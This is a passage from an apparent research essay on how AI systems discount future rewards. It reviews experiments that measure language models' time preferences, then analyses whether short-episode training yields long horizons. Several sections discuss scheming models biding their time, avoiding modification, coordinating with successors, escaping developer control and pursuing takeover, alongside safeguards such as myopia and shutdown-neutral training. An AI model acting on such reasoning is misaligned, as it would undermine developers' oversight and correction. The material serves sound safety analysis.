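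But many positions cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates the tenth should choose the first position, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while an agent that likes only one should choose the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of that outcome instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

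The ranking stops being a problem when one option is close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will. Nearly every agent would want that, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power.

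How much risk an agent will take depends on how it values large amounts of resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional unit less than the one before, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would take a 10 percent chance of 100 units over 2 units for certain. One that values them by the square root of their amount would take the 2 units, so people could pay it not to rebel.

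## Language models choosing between sooner and later rewards

The agents discussed so far are idealized, with credences and discount factors specified in advance. The closest real systems are large language models such as GPT-4o and Claude, which are trained to continue text and then to carry out requests. Nobody sets how much these models value later rewards, so researchers have given them the tests that psychologists give people, which offer a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. If a model values $2,000 in two years the same as $1,000 now, its weight on a two-year delay is one half, and the weights at several delays make up a discount curve. A single discount rate would make this curve exponential, while averaging over several rates would make the curve's discount rate fall with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting.

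### Which models have a discount curve

The clearest positive result comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test also tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. However, the main analysis left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so this trend describes only models with consistent curves.

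In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested did not show ordinary discounting, in which a longer delay requires a larger premium. They offered open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families sums of up to $85 with delays of up to six months, and estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depended on the delay and the premium for waiting. For Qwen3-4B, the premium needed to keep the model indifferent fell as the delay grew. The clearest exception to the overall result was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays, though the size of those premiums changed when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

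Even for Qwen3-8B, the analysis can't distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting, because Tak and colleagues fitted a formula in which the premium required for waiting can only follow a straight line as the delay grows. A hyperbolic discounter's premium is proportional to the delay, but an exponential discounter's premium curves upward.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, began with a 27-question test that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues had used with people. The scoring assumes that a reward's value falls hyperbolically with delay, at a rate set by a constant k, so the reward loses half its value after 1/k days. On this test, the models looked far more patient than people. Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini all had k = 0.0016, so a reward halves in value after 625 days, while people in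 the original control group had k = 0.013, or 77 days.

The researchers then varied the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the choice switched. A chooser with a single k would switch at the same k every time. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, but its k varied, with a median of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657, so it now looked less patient than the human controls. When it wrote out its reasoning, it switched on only 10 questions, and it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week.

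### What moves the answers

The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the sums do. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year sum when the prompt stated no deadline.

| Model | Ten-year sum listed second | Ten-year sum listed first |
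|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum 62 percent of the time overall. This figure mostly reflects a habit of picking the second option, so it does not mean the model has 62 percent credence in a patient discount factor.

The larger models behaved more like discounters. GPT-5.4 chose the later sum 62.5 percent of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000. An exponential discounter would wait for the $100,000 if its rate were below about 18 percent a year, and for the $300,000 if its rate were below 33 percent. But every question used the same two dates, so the answers give a rough limit on the rate and don't show the shape of the discount curve.

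In another part of the experiment, the prompts stated a deadline. When it was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the $20,000 at every such deadline and switched to the larger, later sum at ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the switch in the Claude models to a simple cutoff rule, but switching at ten years is also correct, since the larger sum arrives then. Their stronger evidence for a cutoff rule is that the smaller Claude models went back to following the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mostly chose whichever option came first when the deadline was one to five years away.

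Direct instructions to be patient have had mixed success. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between payments of up to 20 cents a few weeks apart, and asked for the number of the row where the model would first prefer to wait. They converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Telling the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" produced a shift near that size only in DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini. Both also became more patient when cast as a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

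Each answer in this design gives one discount factor, so it can't show the shape of the discount curve. The design also can't measure much patience. Indifference between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks gives a four-week discount factor of 0.95, at which a reward loses about half its value in a year.

Mazyaki and colleagues describe GPT-4o's answers as scattered, close to random numbers, whereas *Utility Engineering* found that the same model's answers followed a smooth hyperbola. The first study asked for a row number and the second for a series of choices between two sums. At the least, a curve from one task is poor evidence of how the model will choose in another.

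### Changing the model from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its choices. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the choice from the activations, and copied activations from one run into another to see whether the choice changed. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. In those layers, the activations for time horizons from seconds to centuries lay in order along a curve. Around the markers between the user's message and the model's reply, this ordering changed to a two-way split between "sooner" and "later".

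Adding a fixed vector to the activations at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and subtracting it made answers more short-term. In longer replies, adding the vector shifted the focus from immediate problems to strategic planning. Adding a larger multiple of the vector degraded the text. Some part of the model therefore influences how it weighs sooner rewards against later ones, but the experiment did not find separate discount rates, each with its own weight. The same layers also carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so they are not devoted to time preference.

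Steering with emotions was less successful. Sadness makes people less patient, and Tak and colleagues tried to induce it in models by prompting and by adding vectors to their activations. Neither method consistently produced normal discounting in models that lacked it.

Research on risk suggests that a model's ranking of options is likely to be more stable than the strength of its preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Every model avoided risk, and rankings were consistent. But moving an option in the list, or adding a plainly worse one, changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Estimating a discount curve depends on these strengths, because the researcher has to find the exact point where a model is indifferent between a sooner and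 a later reward.

### Whose patience the tests measure

*EconEvals* (2025) has the model "making a choice for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The larger sums correspond to interest rates of 1 to 20 percent. The sensible choice depends on what the user could earn elsewhere. If savings accounts pay 4 percent, an assistant should take $110 next year over $100 today even for an impatient user, who could borrow against it. The test can therefore measure what the model has learned about interest rates and typical users without revealing anything about the model's own goals.

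Asking the model to play a person has the same problem. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient. The patients in the original study discounted about twice as steeply as the control group. But when the model wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later sum on 22 of 27 questions, reasoning that waiting would help its recovery. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Even when a prompt addresses the model directly, the money is hypothetical and the model has no use for it.

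Choices with consequences inside a task may be more informative than questionnaire answers. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, all open models with around 30 billion parameters. In questionnaires, all three gave a partner's payoff roughly as much weight as their own, but in games of up to five rounds they gave it almost none. These results concern generosity, but they are a reason to doubt that a questionnaire about delayed money predicts what a model will do over a long task.

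Abels and colleagues also separate two explanations for short-sighted play. Their model of players' choices includes a discount factor, which lowers the weight on later rounds, and a probability that the player plans only one step ahead. A language model that cares about the last round but doesn't plan that far ahead would look impatient, and better planning would make it look patient without changing what it values.

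### From a curve to a mixture

If a model reliably discounts hyperbolically, averaging over discount rates would explain it, but so would imitation, since people tend to discount hyperbolically and models learn from what people write. Doubt about whether the money will arrive would also produce a hyperbola, as when the hazard rate is unknown, and so would a compressed sense of time. If an agent with a single discount rate of 1 treats a delay of t as if it lasted ln(1 + kt), its weight on that delay is e^(−ln(1 + kt)), which equals 1/(1 + kt).

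Some curves with a falling discount rate can't come from averaging over candidate rates. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) describes such curves mathematically and notes that they are upper envelopes of exponentials, meaning that they follow whichever exponential is highest at each date. For example, an agent that follows the higher of 0.5ᵗ and 0.2 × 0.9ᵗ has weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.146, 0.131 and so on. Its discount factor from one step to the next is 0.5 twice, then rises to 0.58 and 0.9. With an average, the factor is already higher at the second step if the candidate rates differ. A researcher with precise data could rule out averaging this way, but not confirm it.

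The data would also have to extend much further. A hyperbolic discount curve with k = 0.05 per month gives a reward five years away a quarter of its present value. An agent that averages over two possible discount rates, with 62 percent credence in 1.53 percent a month and 38 percent in 10 percent a month, has a curve within about 0.011 of that hyperbola at every delay from one to 60 months, the range that *Utility Engineering* used. At 50 years, the hyperbola's weight is about 500 times larger. The lowest rate an averaging agent considers possible determines its distant choices, and five years of answers provide little evidence of how low that rate is. *Utility Engineering* infers from the hyperbolic fits that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the fits don't establish how much weight they place on anything beyond five years.

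Short delays have the opposite problem when the rates are low. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent a year, the averaged rate falls only from 4.0 percent over one month to 3.8 percent over five years. The rates in *EconEvals* go up in steps of one percentage point, which is too coarse to detect that difference.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Evidence about the discount rate should change an averaging agent's choices by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a model is told that a user discounts at either 2 or 10 percent a month, with equal probability, and that nobody can borrow or lend. The model then learns something about the user that raises the probability of the 2 percent rate to 80 percent. The table gives the later sum that should be worth the same as $1,000 now to an agent that averages the scores and to one that averages the two rates and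 discounts at the result.

| Delay | Averaging scores, before evidence | Averaging scores, after | Averaging rates, before | Averaging rates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1,393 | $1,221 | $1,433 | $1,241 |
| 24 months | $2,819 | $1,949 | $4,221 | $2,373 |
| 60 months | $6,586 | $4,142 | $36,598 | $8,671 |

The two agents are hard to tell apart at six months. At 60 months, the evidence lowers the required sum by 37 percent for the agent that averages scores and by 76 percent for the one that averages rates. The first agent's reduction cannot exceed 37.5 percent at any delay, because the evidence raises the weight on the patient rate from 0.5 to 0.8.

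A model might instead pick one of the two rates at random each time it answers. Offered $5,000 in 24 months, it would wait half the time before seeing the evidence and 80 percent of the time afterward, whereas the agent that averages scores would wait every time. In ordinary discounting data, if each rate is constant, the sum at which the model waits half the time follows the median rate, so the discount curve is exponential and only the scatter of answers grows with delay. GPT-4o's curve is hyperbolic, which counts against this explanation unless the people it imitates also discount hyperbolically.

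If a model's answers change with context, further controls are needed to show whether it is averaging over discount rates. A model that merely reacts to the word "patient" would shift just as much when the word describes someone else, or when the evidence is worthless. An averaging agent would shift more for stronger evidence, return to its starting point when two equally strong pieces of evidence conflict, and ignore the order of the options. Researchers could first check the test on models whose habits they know. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to show a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. The same method could produce one copy that discounts by a fixed hyperbola and another that averages over two rates, and a good test should distinguish them.

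Passing the test would show that a model can average over what a user might want. The test is harder to extend to the model's own discount rate, because the evidence would have to be about the model itself, such as a record of its earlier choices or an account of how its developers trained it.

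## A model trained on short episodes: would it average over horizons?

Even someone who knew everything about a model's training might not be able to tell how far ahead the model's own goals reach. Developers score a model's work on tasks and adjust the model toward whatever scored well. An *episode* is the stretch of activity that one score covers, such as a conversation with a user or an hour of work on a program. Carlsmith calls a goal that reaches past the end of the episode a beyond-episode goal, and a model can have one without any effect on its scores.

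### What the scores leave open

Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve each mathematics problem. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and that goal has no five-minute limit. Training corrects the model only if its concern for later lowers its score, as it would if the model spent the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Otherwise a model that cares about the next five minutes and one that cares about the next five hundred years get the same score.

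Suppose developers train a model on the spend-or-build game in ten-step episodes and score its total reward. Building at the first step scores 13.5 and spending throughout scores 10. A model with a discount factor γ below about 2/3 spends, so training changes it. But models with γ = 0.7, γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999999 all build and score 13.5, so the scores rule out low discount factors but set no upper limit. If the episodes last two steps and the game ends with them, spending is best at every discount factor from 0 to 1, and the scores carry no information about patience.

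Developers often want a model to care about what happens after the episode. They reward a chatbot for refusing to help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. They may also score a model on a quick judgement of whether its work will make a company more profitable in three years. Carlsmith thinks that such training makes beyond-episode goals more likely, and that quick judgements are too noisy to distinguish one long-term goal from another. Longer episodes help only a little, since a score given after a month can't depend on what happens trillions of years later. A model may also learn its time limit as 100 clicks, and nothing then fixes how many days that means once it works in the outside world.

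An episode is sometimes longer than its designers think. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple learner chooses each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's learner. Learners trained by policy gradients, which directly reinforce actions that scored well, took the 1 point. Some that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, gave the next day's learner the 10 points almost 90 percent of the time, although the method was supposed to ignore later days.

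### Inferring a horizon from behaviour

An observer who sees a model's choices but not its rewards has a similar difficulty. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe a result of Magnac and Thesmar that for any discount factor below 1, some set of utilities explains the observed choices perfectly. Consider a model that always spends. It may have γ = 0.5 and expect building to bring 1.5 a step. It could equally have γ = 0.99 and value what building brings at only 1 for each later step, so that building is worth 99 in total, less than the 100 from spending. Economists who face this problem usually assume a plausible factor, such as 0.95.

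Researchers can learn more about an agent's discount factor by changing its future payoffs while holding its present ones fixed. For example, firms reveal something about their patience if they respond today to a regulation that will raise their expenses only in later years. Abbring and Daljord prove that such evidence generally narrows the discount factor to a finite list of values, though not always to one. It does identify a single value when one choice ends the game, as building does. The method assumes that the random part of each choice follows a known distribution. Without some such assumption, every discount factor remains possible. The method is hard to apply to language models because the order of the options can affect their choices more than the payoffs do. A model that understood the purpose of the test might also choose its answers to look impatient.

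Researchers can also try to infer discount factors by comparing several agents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who want the same things but plan over different, unknown horizons. If the researcher assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits the experts' behaviour or the researcher finds one that fits but may be false. With more than two experts, however, only a small set of discount factors usually fits, so in many applications the researcher can recover both the factors and the rewards. Developers could apply this method to copies of a model trained on episodes of different lengths, but the copies would have to want the same things, and the different training may prevent that.

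An observer who knows a model's current discount factor still could not safely predict what the model would do if that factor changed. At γ = 0.5, a model spends if building brings less than 2 a step. At γ = 0.99, it builds if building brings more than about 1.01. A model that spent at 0.5 might therefore spend or build at 0.99, depending on a payoff that its past choices did not reveal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves a general version of this for environments that end after a limited number of steps, and the result holds even if the observer knows the exact probability of every choice. A model's past behavior is therefore a poor guide to what it will do if reflection or retraining lengthens its horizon.

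The uncertainty described so far is the observer's, but the argument from doubt to power requires the model itself to be uncertain. Suppose training is equally consistent with a short and a long horizon, and produces a patient model once in a hundred runs. Then one model in a hundred accumulates power. If instead all hundred models give 1 percent credence to being patient, average over horizons on the scale of present rewards, and keep to their plans, all hundred accumulate power. A model could become uncertain in this way if it had to learn about its own goals from outside, as an observer does. Carlsmith imagines a model that doesn't yet have a clear sense of what it values and concludes that it will probably do better to bide its time, avoid modification, and look for more freedom and resources. He treats this as an ordinary argument for keeping options open, and warns that it may be anthropomorphic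 to expect AIs to be as unclear about their motives as people are.

### Would it average?

The four-step argument, as applied to AI systems, is pieced together from several sources. Carlsmith covers beyond-episode goals and uncertainty about goals, but does not consider a model that averages over horizons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) comes closer. Redwood, an AI safety group, uses "fitness-seeker" for a model that wants a high score, or whatever else leads developers to keep and use it. The paper argues that if such a model also has some small long-term goals, those goals are somewhat likely to win out when the model reflects, because short-term goals have little tendency to preserve themselves. This outcome resembles the pull toward patience, but it depends on which goals preserve themselves, not on the size of the stakes.

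The argument's first step assumes that the model has a goal with a discount factor. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is separate from a general ability to pursue goals, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. For a clean model, it makes sense to imagine replacing the single discount factor with a list of candidates. A messy model may have one habit aimed at outcomes a minute away and another aimed at outcomes a month away, with no overall horizon to be unsure about. In either kind of model, some aims have no horizon, such as giving an honest answer whatever it leads to.

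Kokotajlo (2025) distinguishes two ways an AI might mix goals, which bears on whether such a model would average over horizons. In a *weighted compromise*, the AI pursues several goals at once and trades them off against each other. In an *if-else compromise*, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. The distinction comes from *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, which considers what goals an imagined AI that can do a human research engineer's job would have. Kokotajlo and two colleagues put the chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently at 80, 90 and 80 percent, and the chance for weighted compromises at 40, 90 and 80 percent. They were thinking of goals such as following the developers' rules or getting a high score, so applying the distinction to horizons is an extension.

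Averaging over horizons is a weighted compromise. A model with an if-else compromise might instead look two steps ahead in a chat and a hundred steps ahead when it manages a project. It is not uncertain about which horizon to use, and the longer one has no influence on it during the chat. Kokotajlo compares this to someone who has one set of friends at work and another in an activist group, and who takes on each group's aims while with them. This person passes up easy chances to help one group while with the other. The if-else model would likewise pass up an easy chance to gather resources during a chat, whereas an averaging model would take it.

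This protection is weaker for choices that the model cannot undo. Suppose a model has γ = 0.5 in 99 percent of circumstances and γ = 0.99 in the remaining 1 percent, and its circumstances change at random at every step. In the spend-or-build game, it builds the first time its circumstances make it patient, and it cannot reverse that choice when it becomes impatient again. The chance that it has built is 50 percent within 69 steps and 63 percent within 100. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a related point about deployed models that share memory or context. An ambitious goal might need to arise in only one copy, by chance or because a task prompts it, and could then spread to others. An if-else model would avoid this problem if its patient circumstances never occurred or never included an irreversible choice.

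Weighted compromises carry a different risk, which no choice of scale removes. If two actions are equally good under the impatient candidate, the patient candidate determines the choice, however little credence it has. Training does not correct this, because both actions get the same score. Redwood thinks that, for this sort of reason, small long-term motives could lead to substantial *early undermining*, meaning subversive acts whose benefits come only with later models. Some of these acts carry little risk of detection, and the model's short-term motives may give no weight to detection that comes much later. Once an act carries a real risk of a lower score on the present episode, the impatient candidate counts against it, and the size of the credence and the choice of scale matter again.

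Averaging over horizons is clearly right when a model cares only about its score on the present episode but doesn't know how long the episode is. Redwood points out that a takeover is a much more plausible way to get a high score if the model regards its whole deployment as one long episode. The model knows what it values and is unsure only of a fact, so its scores are in the same unit whatever the episode's length. Suppose it gives 99 percent credence to a two-step episode and 1 percent to a hundred-step one, and does not discount within the episode. Spending throughout has an expected score of 2.98 and building at once has 2.97, just as for the agent that is unsure whether its discount factor is 0.5 or 0.99. But the best plan is to spend twice and then build if the episode is still going, which has an expected score of 3.46. At the third step the model knows that the episode is the long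 one, so it has no reason to postpone building any further.

Redwood suggests that training may favour models that always act on the possibility that they are still in training, whatever the evidence, because they keep trying even when they wrongly think training is over. Such a model would base its horizon on the episode lengths it associates with training, even months into deployment.

### Replacement as a cap on patience

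Companies replace their models often, and a model that knows this has a reason, apart from its values, to discount future rewards. Suppose its developers replace or retrain it with probability h at each step, and it gets nothing it cares about afterwards. Replacement then acts as a known hazard rate, and the model behaves as if its discount factor were γ(1−h). Even a candidate discount factor of γ = 1 gives an effective horizon of at most 1/h, or about a year if h is 1/12 per month.

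In a 2023 example, Carlsmith imagines a GPT-6 that cannot escape its developers' control and a GPT-8 that can. GPT-6 has a reason to cooperate with GPT-8's escape only if GPT-8 will share its goals. GPT-6 might pass on its goals by helping to train GPT-7, but it would need to know how to shape GPT-7's goals, get the opportunity, and avoid detection, and GPT-7 would have to do the same with GPT-8. Similar training methods and data might also produce similar goals by default. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be closer to GPT-8's than to a given human's, but adds that different training may make AI values diverge more than human values do.

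Let s be the chance that a replacement shares the model's goals, including its horizon. The goals then survive each step with probability 1 − h(1−s), and the cap on the effective horizon rises to 1/(h(1−s)). The table uses h = 1/12 per month and gives effective horizons in months.

| Chance that a successor shares the goals | Candidate γ = 0.5 | Candidate γ = 0.99 | Candidate γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
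| 0% | 1.8 | 11 | 12 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 20 | 24 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 55 | 120 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 100 | No limit |

Replacement hardly affects the impatient candidate but makes the patient ones much shorter, so it weakens the candidates that would otherwise dominate. But the cap depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured. If successors nearly always share the model's goals, replacement barely limits its patience.

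The cap also matters less if the model can gain power quickly. With a 1 in 12 chance of replacement each month and successors that share none of its goals, a model with γ = 1 would still wait to use its resources if they grew by more than about 9 percent a month. Carlsmith notes that if AI progress is fast when would-be schemers are in training, the time until an opportunity arises may be shorter.

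The cap fails for actions that end the threat of replacement, as an escape might. Suppose the model makes a one-off choice between building now and spending forever, and a present reward counts equally under γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. If nobody ever replaces the model, it builds when its credence in γ = 0.99 is above about 1 percent. If developers replace it with probability 1 in 12 at every step whatever it does, that threshold rises to 13 percent. But if building also puts the model out of their reach from the next step on, the threshold drops to 0.4 percent, lower than with no replacement at all. Replacement makes staying under control less valuable to the model, so escape becomes relatively more attractive. Frequent replacement therefore works as a safeguard only if it comes with security that makes escape unlikely to succeed.

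### Making AI short-sighted on purpose

Some people have proposed short horizons as a safety measure. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post whose writer disclaims any expertise, suggests an AI that only answers questions and whose utility drops permanently to zero after a certain date. Deception takes time to succeed, so if the date is early enough, a long deceptive plan has no value to the AI. The AI might even reveal such plans to people, since it would have no use for them. A physical process inside the machine, perhaps radioactive decay, would track the date.

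*Open Problems with Myopia* considers the extreme case, an agent with γ = 0, and gives it a button to press. Pressing the button gives 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. Refraining stands for deception because both give up reward now for more reward later, so the designers want an agent that always presses. An agent that is sure of γ = 0 presses. The table shows how much credence in γ = 0.99 per episode would make an averaging agent refrain, on two of the common scales.

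| What pressing costs | A reward now counts equally | Total weight on all episodes counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, once, in the next episode | 10% | 92% |
| 10 points in every later episode | 0.1% | 9% |

An agent with 1 percent doubt about its short-sightedness still presses on either scale when the loss happens only once. When the loss recurs forever, it presses only on the second scale. Gaining or losing power has lasting stakes, so designers would most need the short-sightedness to hold in the recurring case.

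*Open Problems with Myopia* describes ways the design can fail even if the agent has no doubt about its discount rate. An agent with γ = 0 may reason that its earlier selves think as it does, so if it doesn't press the button, they probably didn't either, which spared it a loss of 10 points. It may also be unsure where it is in time. If pressing loses 10 points at every step after the thousandth, and the agent gives more than 10 percent credence to being there already, it won't press, even though it cares only about the present step. Or it may have an unwanted short-sighted goal, such as "do not press the button". Training on short episodes also does not guarantee short-sighted thinking.

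Short-sightedness has a drawback even when it works. An agent that gives no weight to anything after Friday has no reason to deceive people for a gain next year, but it also has no reason to avoid poisoning next year's water if that would help it by Friday. Carlsmith points out that developers want models to avoid harms that occur decades later. If short-sighted models don't care about those harms, people have to watch for them.

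Carlsmith suggests that developers could try to train out patience by offering a model the chance to give up reward in the episode for more reward later, and training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands how training works. After that, a model with long-term goals might refuse the offer to protect them. The offers would also have to be large. Suppose an agent has 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99 and 99 percent in γ = 0.5. If a present reward has the same value under both discount rates, the agent gives up a reward now for one 20 steps later only if the later one is at least 122 times as large. If rewards are instead scaled so that both rates have the same total weight over all steps, the multiple is about 6,000. A developer who offered rewards up to 100 times larger would find no sign of patience in either case.

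Redwood proposes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training process inside a sealed environment. A model that wants only a high score now should take the offer, even if its developers then never use it. Redwood expects small long-term motives to make little difference, because the immediate gain is so large. For an averaging model, this depends on whether "small" describes its credence in a long horizon or the weight that horizon carries in the average. Suppose that refusing the offer lets a model earn 1 point at every later step, and that a point now has a weight of 1 under every discount rate. With 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99 and the rest in 0.5, the model takes the offer if the immediate gain is above about 2 points. With the same 1 percent credence in γ = 0.9999, the gain has to exceed about 101 points, roughly fifty times as much.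 A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the model may simply not believe the offer. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that a model may seek its grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

Another approach is to make agents neutral about how long they run, instead of controlling their horizon. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* trains agents in grid worlds to be useful as well as neutral, and reports that they learn both. This might work better than steep discounting when a model is unsure of its own discount rate. If the model has no preference between a short run and a long one under any discount factor it considers possible, a small credence in a patient one gives it no obvious reason to resist shutdown. But the evidence comes from very simple agents, and it is unclear whether the neutrality would survive in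 a model that reasons about its own goals.

Designers can also narrow what a model cares about. Redwood describes how a model could learn to care only about the reinforcement of its current action, while people score each action in training partly by whether they approve of where it leads. A single action leaves very little room for a takeover, but Redwood thinks separate actions might still cooperate, since an action that gained control of the rewards could easily reward the others for their help. The possibility that the model has a long horizon would be easier to outweigh than to rule out, because a model unsure whether it cares about one action or the whole deployment is again unsure of its horizon.

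Short-sighted models could still do long-term work if people judged each step. Carlsmith's example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about approval for its next suggestion could supply the steps, as long as the person can recognise good steps they couldn't have thought of. If the person can't recognise good steps, the plans will probably look good but not work, which Carlsmith regards as a different danger from plans designed to put an AI in power. Competition may push developers toward models with long horizons, because people want AI that pursues next year's profit without someone checking every step.
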